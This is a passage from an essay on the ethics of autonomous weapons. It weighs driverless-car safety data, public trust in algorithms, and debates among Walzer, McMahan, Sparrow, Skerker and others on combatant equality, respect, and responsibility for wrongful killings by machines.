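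The results also apply only to places like those where the cars have driven. Analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall. War would differ from these conditions far more than snow or unmapped roads would. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book that Goldfarb co-wrote, warns against assuming that data from people driving Teslas would apply to soldiers driving tanks on a battlefield.

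No armed force appears to publish comparable figures for autonomous weapons. Such figures would have to include the number of attacks, the number that hit civilians or people out of the fight, and the rate at which soldiers made the same mistakes in similar places. Manufacturers' figures on how accurately their systems recognise objects are not enough, because a correctly recognised object may not be a lawful target.

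The nearest equivalents come from missile defence. In 1992 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, reported that only about 9% of Patriot engagements in the 1991 Gulf War had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead was destroyed. The army had claimed a much higher success rate. The auditors could not tell whether the other engagements had failed, because the records were too poor.

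The Patriots' record of shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003 gives a better count. But with only two shootdowns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000, even if every flight faced the same risk. This uncertainty is unavoidable when the event is rare and the war is short.

The formula for cars can also be used to estimate how much testing an army would need. If soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in one of every 100 attacks (an invented figure), engineers would need about 300 attacks without such a mistake to show that a weapon was better than the soldiers. Somebody would have to establish who was hit in all 300, and the result would hold only for similar places and an enemy that had not changed its behaviour. An army could run many of these trials on a range, with actors and dummy targets, but a real enemy may behave differently from the actors.

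Driverless cars also show why investigators need access to a system's records. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. As Chesterman recounts, federal investigators found that the software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. If a foreign drone destroys a family's car, the family can rarely expect such an account, because the army that attacked them holds the evidence.

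### Which tasks do people think suit algorithms?

People do not distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice, which is better evidence than asking them whether they trust computers.

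In experiments published in 2019 by the marketing researchers Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as giving financial advice. Trust rose when the researchers described a task as one that depends on measurable facts. Describing targeting as "object recognition" might likewise raise the public's trust in machines that do it, whether or not the description is accurate.

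In 2018, however, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected even when the decision turned out well, though less when the machine only gave advice. They objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Chesterman also writes that many people believe a human finger should be on the trigger.

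So there is little sign that the public counts killing in war among the mechanical tasks it would leave to a computer. However, these studies did not ask people to rate killing as objective or subjective, and people may object to a machine making a decision they consider easy. What people say may also differ from what they do, as when the volunteers in Holbrook's experiments deferred to a robot about whether to fire a missile.

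## Is killing in war morally different from other killing?

The law lets soldiers kill a sleeping enemy because of the army he belongs to, but philosophers disagree about whether morality does too. Their disagreement matters to the argument from simplicity because it concerns how much a person must know before killing somebody in war. A camera that recognises uniforms can establish most of what matters if belonging to an army makes a man liable to be killed, but very little if his liability depends on what he has done and whether his side is in the right.

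Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, defended the first view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, is the best-known defender of the second.

### Walzer and the men in the trenches

Walzer starts from soldiers' experience. In a passage reprinted in the Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*, he describes men in the trenches who hate the enemy so much that they leave enemy wounded to die and kill prisoners. In letters and memoirs, though, such men often recognise that the soldiers opposite did not start the war either. They see them as "poor sods, just like me", and Walzer calls the soldiers on both sides moral equals. Because soldiers are not criminals, whichever side they fight for, they may try to kill each other, but they may not cut the throats of the wounded or shoot men who are trying to surrender. Philosophers call this doctrine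 the moral equality of combatants.

Walzer also has to explain how a blameless man loses his right not to be killed. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds two arguments in Walzer's book. One is that anybody who threatens my life sets himself apart from me and so becomes a legitimate target. The other is that a soldier has allowed the state to make him dangerous, even if he had few options. Neither argument depends on whether the war is just, because Walzer holds political leaders responsible for the war itself and soldiers only for how they fight it.

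This view has hard consequences. The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German bathing behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Walzer is somewhat uneasy about the case but thinks the German was a legitimate target.

The appeal to danger is weakest for soldiers who don't fight. *War Crimes*, a 2008 chapter on how killing in war goes beyond self-defence, points out that soldiers may attack uniformed cooks, drivers, mechanics and bookkeepers. An army bookkeeper is hardly more dangerous than a civilian scientist who designs missiles. McMahan infers that Walzer must really be relying on group membership. According to Lazar, Walzer later argued that members of an army at war are liable whatever they do as individuals.

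Membership in the enemy's war effort is easy to check, but using it to decide who may be killed can give odd results. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, consider the claim that Werner Heisenberg deliberately slowed Germany's work on a nuclear bomb. If he did, he was part of Germany's war effort while helping to defeat it, and it would be strange to say that killing him would not have wronged him.

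### McMahan and the bank robber

In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) argues that soldiers who invade another country without a just cause are in the same position as a thief in an example from Walzer. The thief is robbing a bank and shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The thief may have feared for his life, but he is still a murderer, because he had no right to rob the bank and so no right to defend himself against its guards.

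Walzer argues that soldiers, unlike a thief who chooses to rob a bank, have hardly any choice because states conscript, deceive and threaten them. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates these pressures, and that they could at most excuse what soldiers do. A man who shoots a stranger because kidnappers are holding his family may deserve little blame, but he still wrongs the stranger.

McMahan also considers a surprise attack on an army that is at home, not mobilised and planning no war. Its soldiers threaten nobody. If soldiers become legitimate targets by posing a threat, the invaders do wrong by killing them on the first day, but may kill the survivors once they begin to mobilise. Stranger still, on this view the invaders could make even the first attack permissible by announcing it early enough for the soldiers to pick up their weapons.

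To work out what makes someone liable to be killed, McMahan imagines a villain who kidnaps a woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down. An accident then leaves the villain in bed on a respirator. As the woman approaches, you can save yourself only by shooting her or by escaping in the villain's car, which needs the battery from his respirator to start. The villain no longer threatens anyone, but McMahan thinks that if you kill either of them it should be him, because he is responsible for the fact that someone has to die. McMahan concludes that people become liable to be killed by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they pose it themselves.

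Responsibility in this sense does not require blame. A soldier who sincerely and reasonably believes his government's lies is still responsible for the threat he chose to pose. So nearly all soldiers who fight without a just cause are liable to be killed, while those who resist them by lawful means keep their right not to be killed, as the bank guard does.

Responsibility also comes in degrees. In the 1991 Gulf War, McMahan says, all Iraqi soldiers were fighting to keep Kuwait, which Iraq had unjustly invaded. But the Republican Guard were well-paid volunteers, while many of the soldiers in the desert were conscripts whose government had threatened their families. He thinks the coalition may have had a duty to accept greater risks to its own soldiers to reduce harm to the conscripts.

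The same reasoning makes some civilians liable to be killed. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and McMahan thinks they were at least as responsible for the resulting deaths as the soldiers. If killing the executives would have prevented the coup as effectively as killing soldiers, it might have been the better choice. Critics fear that this reasoning would expose whole populations to attack. Lazar notes that up to a quarter of people in modern industrialised countries work in war-related industries, and many others pay taxes or vote. McMahan replies that most civilians bear so little responsibility, and contribute so little to the war, that killing them would be wholly disproportionate.

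Even an attacker who follows the rule of proportionality may need to know whether his cause is just. Lazar argues that Islamic State's capture of Mosul was not worth any innocent deaths. In the earlier inequality, an unjust victory has no value to multiply by *k*, so no number of civilian deaths is acceptable. Two armies could agree on *k* and on every estimate of the blast, and it would still be wrong for the one with the unjust cause to drop the bomb.

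The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects that soldiers with a just cause also endanger innocent people, which might make them liable too. McMahan answers that many such soldiers never directly endanger anyone innocent during a war. His answer preserves his general point, but it adds the question of whether each particular soldier has directly endangered an innocent person.

### What can a soldier know?

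The bank robbery analogy is persuasive partly because the thief knows he is robbing a bank, whereas most soldiers on both sides believe they are in the guards' position. Walzer replied to McMahan that war overrides individuality, and Barry and Christie quote his claim that it makes proper attention to each person's moral standing "impossible". For example, an infantryman crossing a field cannot find out which of the men shooting at him volunteered.

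McMahan largely accepts this about individuals. He says soldiers have to act on the best presumptions they can form, so those with a just cause should generally presume that enemy soldiers are liable and enemy civilians are not. But in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, McMahan (2007) argues that ignorance about the war itself is different. A soldier who does not know whether his cause is just has a reason to refuse to fight, since by obeying he risks killing innocent people. Refusing to fight in a just war, though, may leave the people it is meant to protect undefended.

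Barry and Christie think ignorance should count for more than McMahan allows. In a 1962 New York case they discuss, a man named Young saw two middle-aged men struggling with a youth and went to the youth's rescue. The men turned out to be plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one of them suffered a broken leg. Young did what people would want a brave passer-by to do on the evidence he had, so it is hard to believe that this made him liable to serious harm.

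Some soldiers resemble Young, such as Barry and Christie's example of a North Korean whose government has taught him all his life that his country is under attack. They conclude that blameless soldiers are not liable even when their cause is unjust, so combatants on opposite sides are only sometimes moral equals. Others might still be justified in stopping such a soldier, but they would have to give his life about as much weight as the lives of the people he threatens.

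This is a sensible middle position, but it makes the killer's task harder than either Walzer or McMahan does, because somebody would have to find out what the enemy soldier believed and whether he had good reason to believe it.

### A rule for both sides

McMahan does not want to write his theory into law. In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, he argues that the law should treat soldiers on both sides alike. Nearly all soldiers think their cause is just, so both armies would claim any permission the law gave only to the just side. No international court can tell them during a war which side is right. If victors could punish every soldier on the losing side, losing armies would have a reason to keep fighting. McMahan therefore distinguishes the "deep morality" of war from the laws of war, which are conventions that limit its destruction.

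Yitzhak Benbaji gives the convention a stronger basis. In *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention*, he calls McMahan's critique "accurate and powerful" but still defends the traditional rules, arguing that soldiers accept rules that are fair and useful to everyone. Boxers who enter a ring give up their right not to be hit and gain permission to hit back. Similarly, soldiers who take up arms accept that the enemy may attack them. Benbaji later developed this argument with Daniel Statman.

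McMahan replies that a better comparison would be a man picnicking in the ring with his family when a boxer attacks him. The man does not agree to a match by defending himself. Barry and Christie add that real boxers sign waivers, whereas conscripts have little choice about accepting the rules of war. These objections are strong where one side is plainly the victim of aggression. Benbaji's argument works better for volunteers in a war where both sides' causes are doubtful.

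If Benbaji is right, soldiers change their rights by accepting the rules, so applying the simple rule also gives the correct moral answer. But an agreement between soldiers may not extend to machines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that soldiers give up their protection only to other agents who can understand the value of a human life, and that an army cannot transfer this permission to a robot. States could presumably agree on different terms, but until they do, anyone who relies on the agreement to show that the decision is simple has to explain why it covers machines.

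Lazar is less attached to combatant equality, which he says "one can take or leave". His reason is that soldiers who fight unjustly would ignore any rule that told them to stop. He cares much more about protecting civilians. One of his arguments in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) is that killing a civilian is more reckless than killing a soldier, because the civilian is more likely to be innocent. On this argument, a uniform is evidence about whether its wearer is liable to be killed. Such evidence can justify a general rule, but better evidence about a particular person may outweigh it.

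### One conscript asleep in a barracks

Suppose an officer has to decide whether to bomb a barracks where a nineteen-year-old conscript is asleep. The table lists what somebody would have to establish on each view.

| Question | On Walzer's view | On McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Does he belong to the enemy's forces, and is he something other than a medic or chaplain? | Yes | Yes, as evidence that he shares in the threat |
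| Is he wounded, or has he surrendered? | Yes | Yes |
| How many civilians would die, and for what military gain? | Yes | Yes, and the gain counts only if the aim is just |
| Is the officer's own side fighting a just war? | No, political leaders answer for that | Yes, before anything else |
| Is he capable of moral choice? | No | Yes, though nearly every soldier is |
| Did he volunteer, or did someone force or deceive him? | No | Yes, because it affects how much harm is proportionate |
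| Would less force stop the threat? | Only in general terms | Yes |

If the conscript's army has invaded the officer's country, McMahan would presume that the conscript is liable even while asleep, because he is taking part in an attack that will continue in the morning. If the officer's army is the invader, the conscript is like the bank guard, and killing him would wrong him even if he were awake and armed. A thermal camera would show the same sleeping figure in both cases.

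The law may also be less simple than Walzer's column suggests. Many lawyers think an attacker may kill a combatant wherever he is unless he offers to surrender. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues instead that states have agreed to important restraints on deadly force. A bomber crew could not take the conscript prisoner, but a raiding party that found him unarmed and alone might.

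### Is the rule simple, or the morality?

Many countries let people vote from the age of 18, a rule a clerk can apply by reading a date of birth. Legislators chose an age because judging each person's political maturity would be difficult and officials would abuse the power to do it. If McMahan is right, status-based targeting is similar. States let soldiers kill by status partly because soldiers know so little about one another, so the simplicity of the rule is poor evidence that the moral question is simple.

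A defender can answer that the machine need only apply the rule. Just as the clerk does nothing wrong by ignoring maturity, a weapon that applies a justified convention might do nothing wrong by ignoring responsibility. This is a good reply for the law's prohibitions. McMahan himself thinks soldiers should obey the bans on killing civilians and prisoners in all but the most extreme circumstances, even when they believe they have found an exception.

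It is less convincing about permissions. The law permits a soldier in an unjust war to kill the people resisting him, and McMahan says the soldier should not use that permission. Two enemy armies could apply the status rule perfectly and both conclude they may fire, although their causes can rarely both be just.

Part of the defender's argument still holds, because people could decide whether a war is just before launching a weapon, rather than again for every target. If they decided correctly, the weapon's task would not be much harder under McMahan's presumptions than under Walzer's view. But McMahan hopes that soldiers who doubt their cause will refuse to fight, and that fear of widespread refusal will deter governments from starting unjust wars. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers, so it would have less reason to fear their refusal.

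In *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis*, Finkelstein (2016) rejects the distinction between a simple convention and a deeper morality. She argues that the rule of law would not apply in war unless combatants on both sides had an equal right to kill. If she is right, combatant status settles more of the moral question. However, she thinks this equality may not extend to unlawful combatants. If it doesn't, a weapon would have to determine whether its target was a lawful combatant, which can be difficult when fighters wear no uniform.

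### Would a better-informed machine have to use what it knows?

McMahan argues that respect for people's rights requires us to try to overcome the limits on what soldiers can know, and that the case for some traditional rules will weaken as those limits disappear. He has in mind an impartial international court that could rule on the justice of a war while it was going on. But a machine with more information about its targets would also remove some of those limits.

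Suppose an army's targeting system uses captured recruitment files to establish that one barracks houses conscripts whose families the regime has threatened, and another houses well-paid volunteers. Bombing either would delay the enemy's offensive by the same amount and endanger no civilians. Walzer's view allows an officer choosing between them to bomb either, but on McMahan's view he should choose the volunteers, and he can no longer use the excuse that nobody could tell the two groups apart.

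On Benbaji's view, better information would not by itself change anybody's rights, because ignorance is not the only reason soldiers accept the rule that treats them all alike. States would have to agree on a new rule. Walzer's practical reply to McMahan would lose some force, since it would no longer be impossible to consider soldiers individually, but his argument from membership would remain. So better information creates a duty to use it only if ignorance was the main reason for treating all soldiers alike.

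Even then, there is a better case for using the information to spare people than for using it to find more people to kill. The same system might identify a newspaper owner who campaigned for an unjust invasion, and McMahan's theory implies that he could be liable to attack. But McMahan supports an absolute legal ban on attacking civilians because both sides would claim any exception. The files may also be wrong. If the officer spares a volunteer by mistake, his own troops may face more danger, but if he kills the wrong newspaper owner, an innocent man dies and the army may never find out.

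A government is also unlikely to use weapons that can assess whether its cause is just, which on McMahan's view matters more than how each enemy soldier was recruited. In 1991 an Iraqi system could have identified every volunteer and reservist in the American army, but on this view Iraq would have had a moral right to kill almost none of them because its cause was unjust.

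## If the decision were simple, would it still need a human being?

The second premise of the argument from simplicity, that people may delegate simple decisions to machines, is true of many decisions. Few people mind that a smoke detector turns on the sprinklers without a person's approval. But suppose a hospital had a machine that could carry out the standard tests for brain death without error. Many people would still object if the hospital let the machine turn off the ventilator without a person's approval.

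To examine the premise by itself, suppose the armoured vehicle is now certainly an enemy tank, on an empty road miles from any village. Its crew are unhurt and still fighting, and the attacker's cause is just. A weapon that never makes mistakes finds and destroys the tank, as a human gunner would have. Do the crew have a complaint they would not have had against the gunner?

Skerker and colleagues call such objections deontological, meaning that they count against a weapon even if using it would win a just war with the fewest deaths on every side. Improving the weapon's sensors therefore cannot remove these objections.

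### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that anyone can write morality down as rules. They also object that a machine cannot act for reasons. On the accounts they find most plausible, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. A weapon might hold fire because its software classified an image of a man as "surrendering", but it would not hold fire because killing him would be wrong.

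They support the objection with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mostly by that group invades his own, he eagerly enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but he does it out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but does not see harm to them as a reason against doing anything. He follows orders well and also obeys every rule. Many people think it would be wrong to send either man to war. A machine resembles the sociopath, so adopting autonomous weapons would be something like recruiting sociopaths as a policy, which is worse than failing to screen out a few.

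The just war tradition gives this some support. It requires a right intention for going to war, and Christian writers since Augustine have also cared about the spirit in which individual soldiers fight.

The racist soldier is weak evidence against machines, however, because a machine has no hatred. Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, admit that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. So the case against machines rests on the sociopath, and it is hard to say whom he wrongs. He may trouble us because we doubt that he would keep obeying the rules, but the example excludes that possibility. We may then be judging his character, and the tank crew could reasonably say that their killer's character makes little difference to them.

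The objection also has to be weighed against the lives a better machine would save. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discussing the article, imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the facts, and a machine with no moral judgement that attacks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50, and it would be hard to justify the extra 150 to the victims on the grounds that the soldier understood what he was doing.

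Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that such gains could outweigh their objection. They apply the same reasoning to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. They would object that, unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose its victims, and would do so without the right reasons. But its ability to spare civilians would count in its favour. They therefore treat their objection as one consideration against autonomous weapons, not as grounds for an absolute ban.

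#### Would the objection rule out driverless cars?

Critics of such arguments suspect a double standard. A driverless car cannot act for the right reasons either, and it may have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a wall. Yet many people welcome driverless cars if they crash less often than human drivers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also condemn driverless cars.

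A car seldom has to choose who will die, whereas an autonomous weapon may do so on every mission. The objection therefore weighs less against cars, but it still applies to them. A better reply to the charge is that killing somebody is a failure for a car but usually a success for a weapon. We may care more about the reasons behind a death that somebody sought than about those behind an accident. This gives critics of autonomous weapons a principled distinction, though it does not show that the reasons have to be present when the weapon strikes.

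They might instead be the commander's reasons. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes Burri's 2018 argument that such weapons "don't have to be morally sophisticated deliberators". He says it is enough for a conscientious officer to send them only where they can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. The officer who sent the weapon after the tank may have had excellent reasons, but they may not have been reasons for killing these particular men, whom the officer had never seen.

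### What does respect require?

In a 1972 article, "War and Massacre", the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation. Sparrow thinks this explains the rule of distinction, because an attacker who asks whether a man is a civilian acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as a person even if the answer is that he may be killed. When a machine selects its target, Sparrow argues, this relation between people is missing, because in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

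The most obvious reply is that armies already kill people without knowing who they are. Sparrow himself gives the example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine is even more like an autonomous weapon, since the soldiers who lay it can't know who will step on it. If the officer and the soldiers can stand in the right relation to their victims, so can someone who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow concedes this, but says many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing too, so the comparison might equally make them think worse of those weapons.

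Skerker and colleagues question whether Nagel's principle is about the killer at all. As they read it, an attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or location. A machine that attacked only enemy soldiers could meet this standard, which an artillery barrage on a whole district would fail. This seems a fair reading of Nagel's worry, though it fits volunteers better than conscripts, who may have chosen very little.

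Other critics object on grounds of human dignity. The philosopher Leonard Kahn argued in 2022 that these critics have struggled to name a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Other weapons share the features they usually mention. Mines also kill unknown people, missiles also kill from far away, and homing torpedoes also strike with nobody watching. The most distinctive feature is that the machine selects which person to attack. Kahn takes that concern seriously, but he thinks it supports restrictions on autonomous weapons rather than a complete ban.

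#### What the act expresses

Sparrow has a second argument for anyone who regards the weapon as a mere tool. On that view, the relation between persons is between the officer and the people the weapon kills, but it may be a relation of contempt. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any particular custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes this to mean that most people already see such killing as treating human beings "like vermin".

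Defenders answer that a missile causes the same wounds whether it comes from a manned helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow replies that if the officer kills by means of the aircraft, his weapon is the whole aircraft, not just the missile. In that case, we could not tell from the victim's wounds whether the officer had chosen a disrespectful way to inflict them.

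If robots become ordinary, sending one to kill may no longer express contempt. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect this change in custom. They compare robots to self-checkout tills, which shoppers disliked at first but got used to, and to artillery, which few people now consider more disrespectful than fighting face to face. In support, they also cite Nagel's remark that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury "in our culture".

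Simpson and Müller say that nobody can know whether this prediction will come true. People did not get used to poison gas. Even if attitudes do change, a custom can bind people while it lasts. For example, a soldier may not mutilate a corpse today even if his grandchildren might think nothing of it.

But the objection is limited because it rests on custom. If two armies regarded fighting with robots as normal, neither would insult the other by using them. The tank crew's complaint therefore depends on how people in their time understand being killed by one. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

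### The soldiers' contract

Skerker and colleagues look for a firmer basis in the moral equality of combatants, which they explain by how people give up rights to institutions. A tourist gives up her right not to be arrested by the local police, provided that they act properly and serve a just institution, so they can arrest her without wronging her. Soldiers similarly give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gain the right to attack them in return. They do not give it up to everyone, so a passing civilian may not shoot them.

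Permission to kill in war cannot be handed to a machine, because only someone capable of having duties can hold it. The article draws a comparison with an accountant whose client has let him see her finances, but who may not send her documents to another firm. Similarly, a business executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An army that sent trained dogs, children or sadistic killers into battle would wrong the enemy soldiers they killed, even if those soldiers were otherwise lawful targets.

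Skerker and colleagues think a machine cannot grasp the gravity of killing because it has no life of its own to value. People learn what a life is worth by caring about their own plans, failing at some of them and knowing they will die. They can then recognise that another person's life matters to him in the same way. A weapon can record everything it has done, but it cannot look back on the record as its own history. A missile officer on a submarine never sees his victims, but he can grasp the gravity of killing them, and this ability is what matters, whether or not he uses it.

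So the tank crew do have a complaint against the enemy officer. They gave him permission to attack them, and he handed the task to a weapon that could not have that permission. Skerker and colleagues therefore conclude that every human target of an autonomous weapon is illegitimate, however accurate the weapon is.

They limit this argument to volunteers serving reasonably just states, and leave aside the harder argument for why conscripts would be bound. They also want to explain why so many people recoil from killer robots, and that explanation could be correct even if the moral equality of combatants were false. One of the three authors does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist.

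A referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If a weapon is too crude to follow the rules of war, it is only a tool and the officer does the killing. If it can follow them, it must have the abilities of a moral agent, so soldiers could give it their permission after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the first half but reject the second, because a machine might follow the rules better than soldiers just by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, without understanding why the rules matter. This is plausible, since a calculator makes fewer mistakes than an accountant without understanding money.

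However, on their view an ordinary landmine is a tool and does not breach the contract, because it does not select anyone. If engineers gave the mine a camera and software that spared medics and surrendering soldiers, it would start selecting people, and laying it might then wrong every soldier it killed. This is odd, because most soldiers would rather cross a field with the second kind of mine. If the contract is supposed to reflect what soldiers on both sides would accept for their mutual benefit, they might well accept that mine.

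Skerker and colleagues can reply that a permission does not become possible just because it would be useful. But soldiers could give the permission to the enemy officer instead of the mine, allowing him to attack them with weapons that select targets, just as they permit him to use artillery. Skerker and colleagues reject this because they think the officer no longer counts as the one targeting the soldiers. That claim needs an argument about who does the killing.

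### Systematic killing

Arkin worries about soldiers who kill in anger or fear. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more worried about calm, organised killing. In the Second Boer War, the British swept the countryside for guerrillas as if on a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out civilians as they went. In Vietnam, commanders' demand for a high body count encouraged American troops to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a possible enemy. An American medic called the system "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but say they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide.

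They describe harm to two groups, the first being the targets. A system sorts them into fixed categories and ignores individual differences that might show some should be spared. An intelligence source said that in the American drone programme, a man under surveillance became a "selector", and analysts eventually stopped using his name.

The second group is the people who carry out the killing. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

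- Authorisation, in which people leave the moral question to someone in charge. With autonomous weapons, they may leave it to a computer that seems to know better.
- Routinisation, in which an organisation divides killing into small technical tasks, so that fewer moments arise when anybody might stop and object.
- Dehumanisation, in which people cease to see the victims as human and, by merely obeying, lose some of their own ability to make moral choices.

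Barack Obama said of the drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice.

Some of this argument would not apply to a perfect machine. It would not have mistaken a farmer's hat for a uniform, and if its instructions were just, its categories would include nobody who should be spared. But the effect on an army could remain. If killing takes its members no effort and causes them no distress, they may gradually accept looser instructions, which the machine would also carry out without error.

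But human beings did the killing in all of these examples. They could understand what they were doing and refuse to do it, but too few refused. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that people constantly fall short, and answer that machines lack "the very capacity" to do better. That repeats the complaint about the sociopath, and the history cannot show how much difference the capacity makes. The drone programme also suggests that it may make more difference to the crews than to policymakers. Many drone crews found their work intimate and distressing, but according to Renic and Schwarz the dehumanising took place mainly among policymakers. The crews' distress did not stop the standards for choosing targets from slipping.

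Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, see an advantage in removing people, because machines could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe was wrong. This would benefit the soldiers, but their distress is also one of the ways an army finds out that it is doing something wrong.

The claim about armies is the easiest of these objections to test. Researchers could compare how a force's targeting rules change over several years with and without autonomous weapons. For now, the historical cases are a good reason to watch for such changes but weak evidence that autonomous weapons would cause them.

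### Does the machine decide, or the commander?

A commander who kills the tank crew can have the right reasons, respect them as persons and use the permission they gave him, but a machine that kills them can do none of these things. Wood thinks the commander does the killing, because a weapon only executes a process that a commander has decided to start. Heller agrees, in a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, that autonomous weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them".

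Renic and Schwarz call such claims true but incomplete. Engineers train these systems as well as program them, and many of the calculations that lead to an attack run without human supervision. Renic and Schwarz cite the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who argues that anyone who designs a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control has delegated the legal and ethical judgements to it.

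Sparrow is tempted to describe an autonomous weapon both as a tool and as something that makes its own decisions. He notes that people who praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions alone find it harder to call the same weapon a mere tool. He suspects that a machine might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interrupt the commander's intention without being a moral agent. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons now being designed will probably have no agency, and for these he relies on the argument about what the act expresses.

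The disagreement comes partly from the word "decide". A thermostat decides when the heating comes on, in the sense that its reading determines the outcome. An autonomous weapon decides in this sense whether the tank crew die. Deciding can also mean weighing reasons, which a weapon may never do. Wood seems right that the weapon does not decide in this second sense, but it does not follow that the commander did. An officer who sends a loitering weapon to a stretch of road has weighed the reasons for attacking armour there, but not the reasons for attacking this tank, which possibly nobody has weighed.

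This hardly matters if the road is empty and the enemy is still fighting, because nothing about this tank would have changed the officer's mind. An artillery officer shelling a trench is in much the same position. It matters much more if the first officer would have called off the attack had he seen what the weapon's sensors detected.

Wood's view also creates a problem for the argument from simplicity. If machines never decide anything, nobody delegates a decision to them, however simple. A defender of the argument who agrees with Wood should instead claim that some decisions to kill are simple enough for a commander to make in advance, without seeing the target.

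### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Who decides has practical consequences when something goes wrong. Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly face one if the machine made the choice. The designers built it to learn and so could not predict what it would do, the commander did not control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Because fighting justly requires that somebody be answerable for deaths, he concluded that it is wrong for armies to use such weapons.

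Unlike the objections about reasons and respect, this one depends on the machine making mistakes. Skerker and colleagues point out that it is puzzling why anyone would need to take the blame for a flawless machine, since it would make no errors. But no army will have a flawless machine, so the objection still matters in practice.

Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow by comparing the machine to a child soldier. They accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody may have been fully responsible for his death. But when children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in central Africa, its leader Joseph Kony and his lieutenants were clearly responsible, because they had armed the children and led them into the killing. Someone who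 gives a weapon to an agent that is not competent to use it is responsible for the results. The comparison works well against Sparrow, since a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon knows that it is unpredictable.

#### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, called a tolerance level. The builder is to blame if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete, but nobody is to blame if it falls in the kind of flood expected once in 300 years and strengthening it against such a flood would have been a poor use of money.

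They would treat weapons the same way. Public authorities would set the standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Suppose the standard rightly allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If everybody had done their part, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. The attack would still violate the civilian's right not to be attacked, and somebody might owe the family compensation, just as a drug company may owe it for a rare side effect of a drug it was right to sell.

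In their article, Simpson and Müller mainly ask whether such a standard could be fair to the civilian. Arkin defends autonomous weapons by appealing to the total number of lives saved, but they want a defence that does not sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a small risk of death and a government can choose how to reduce it.

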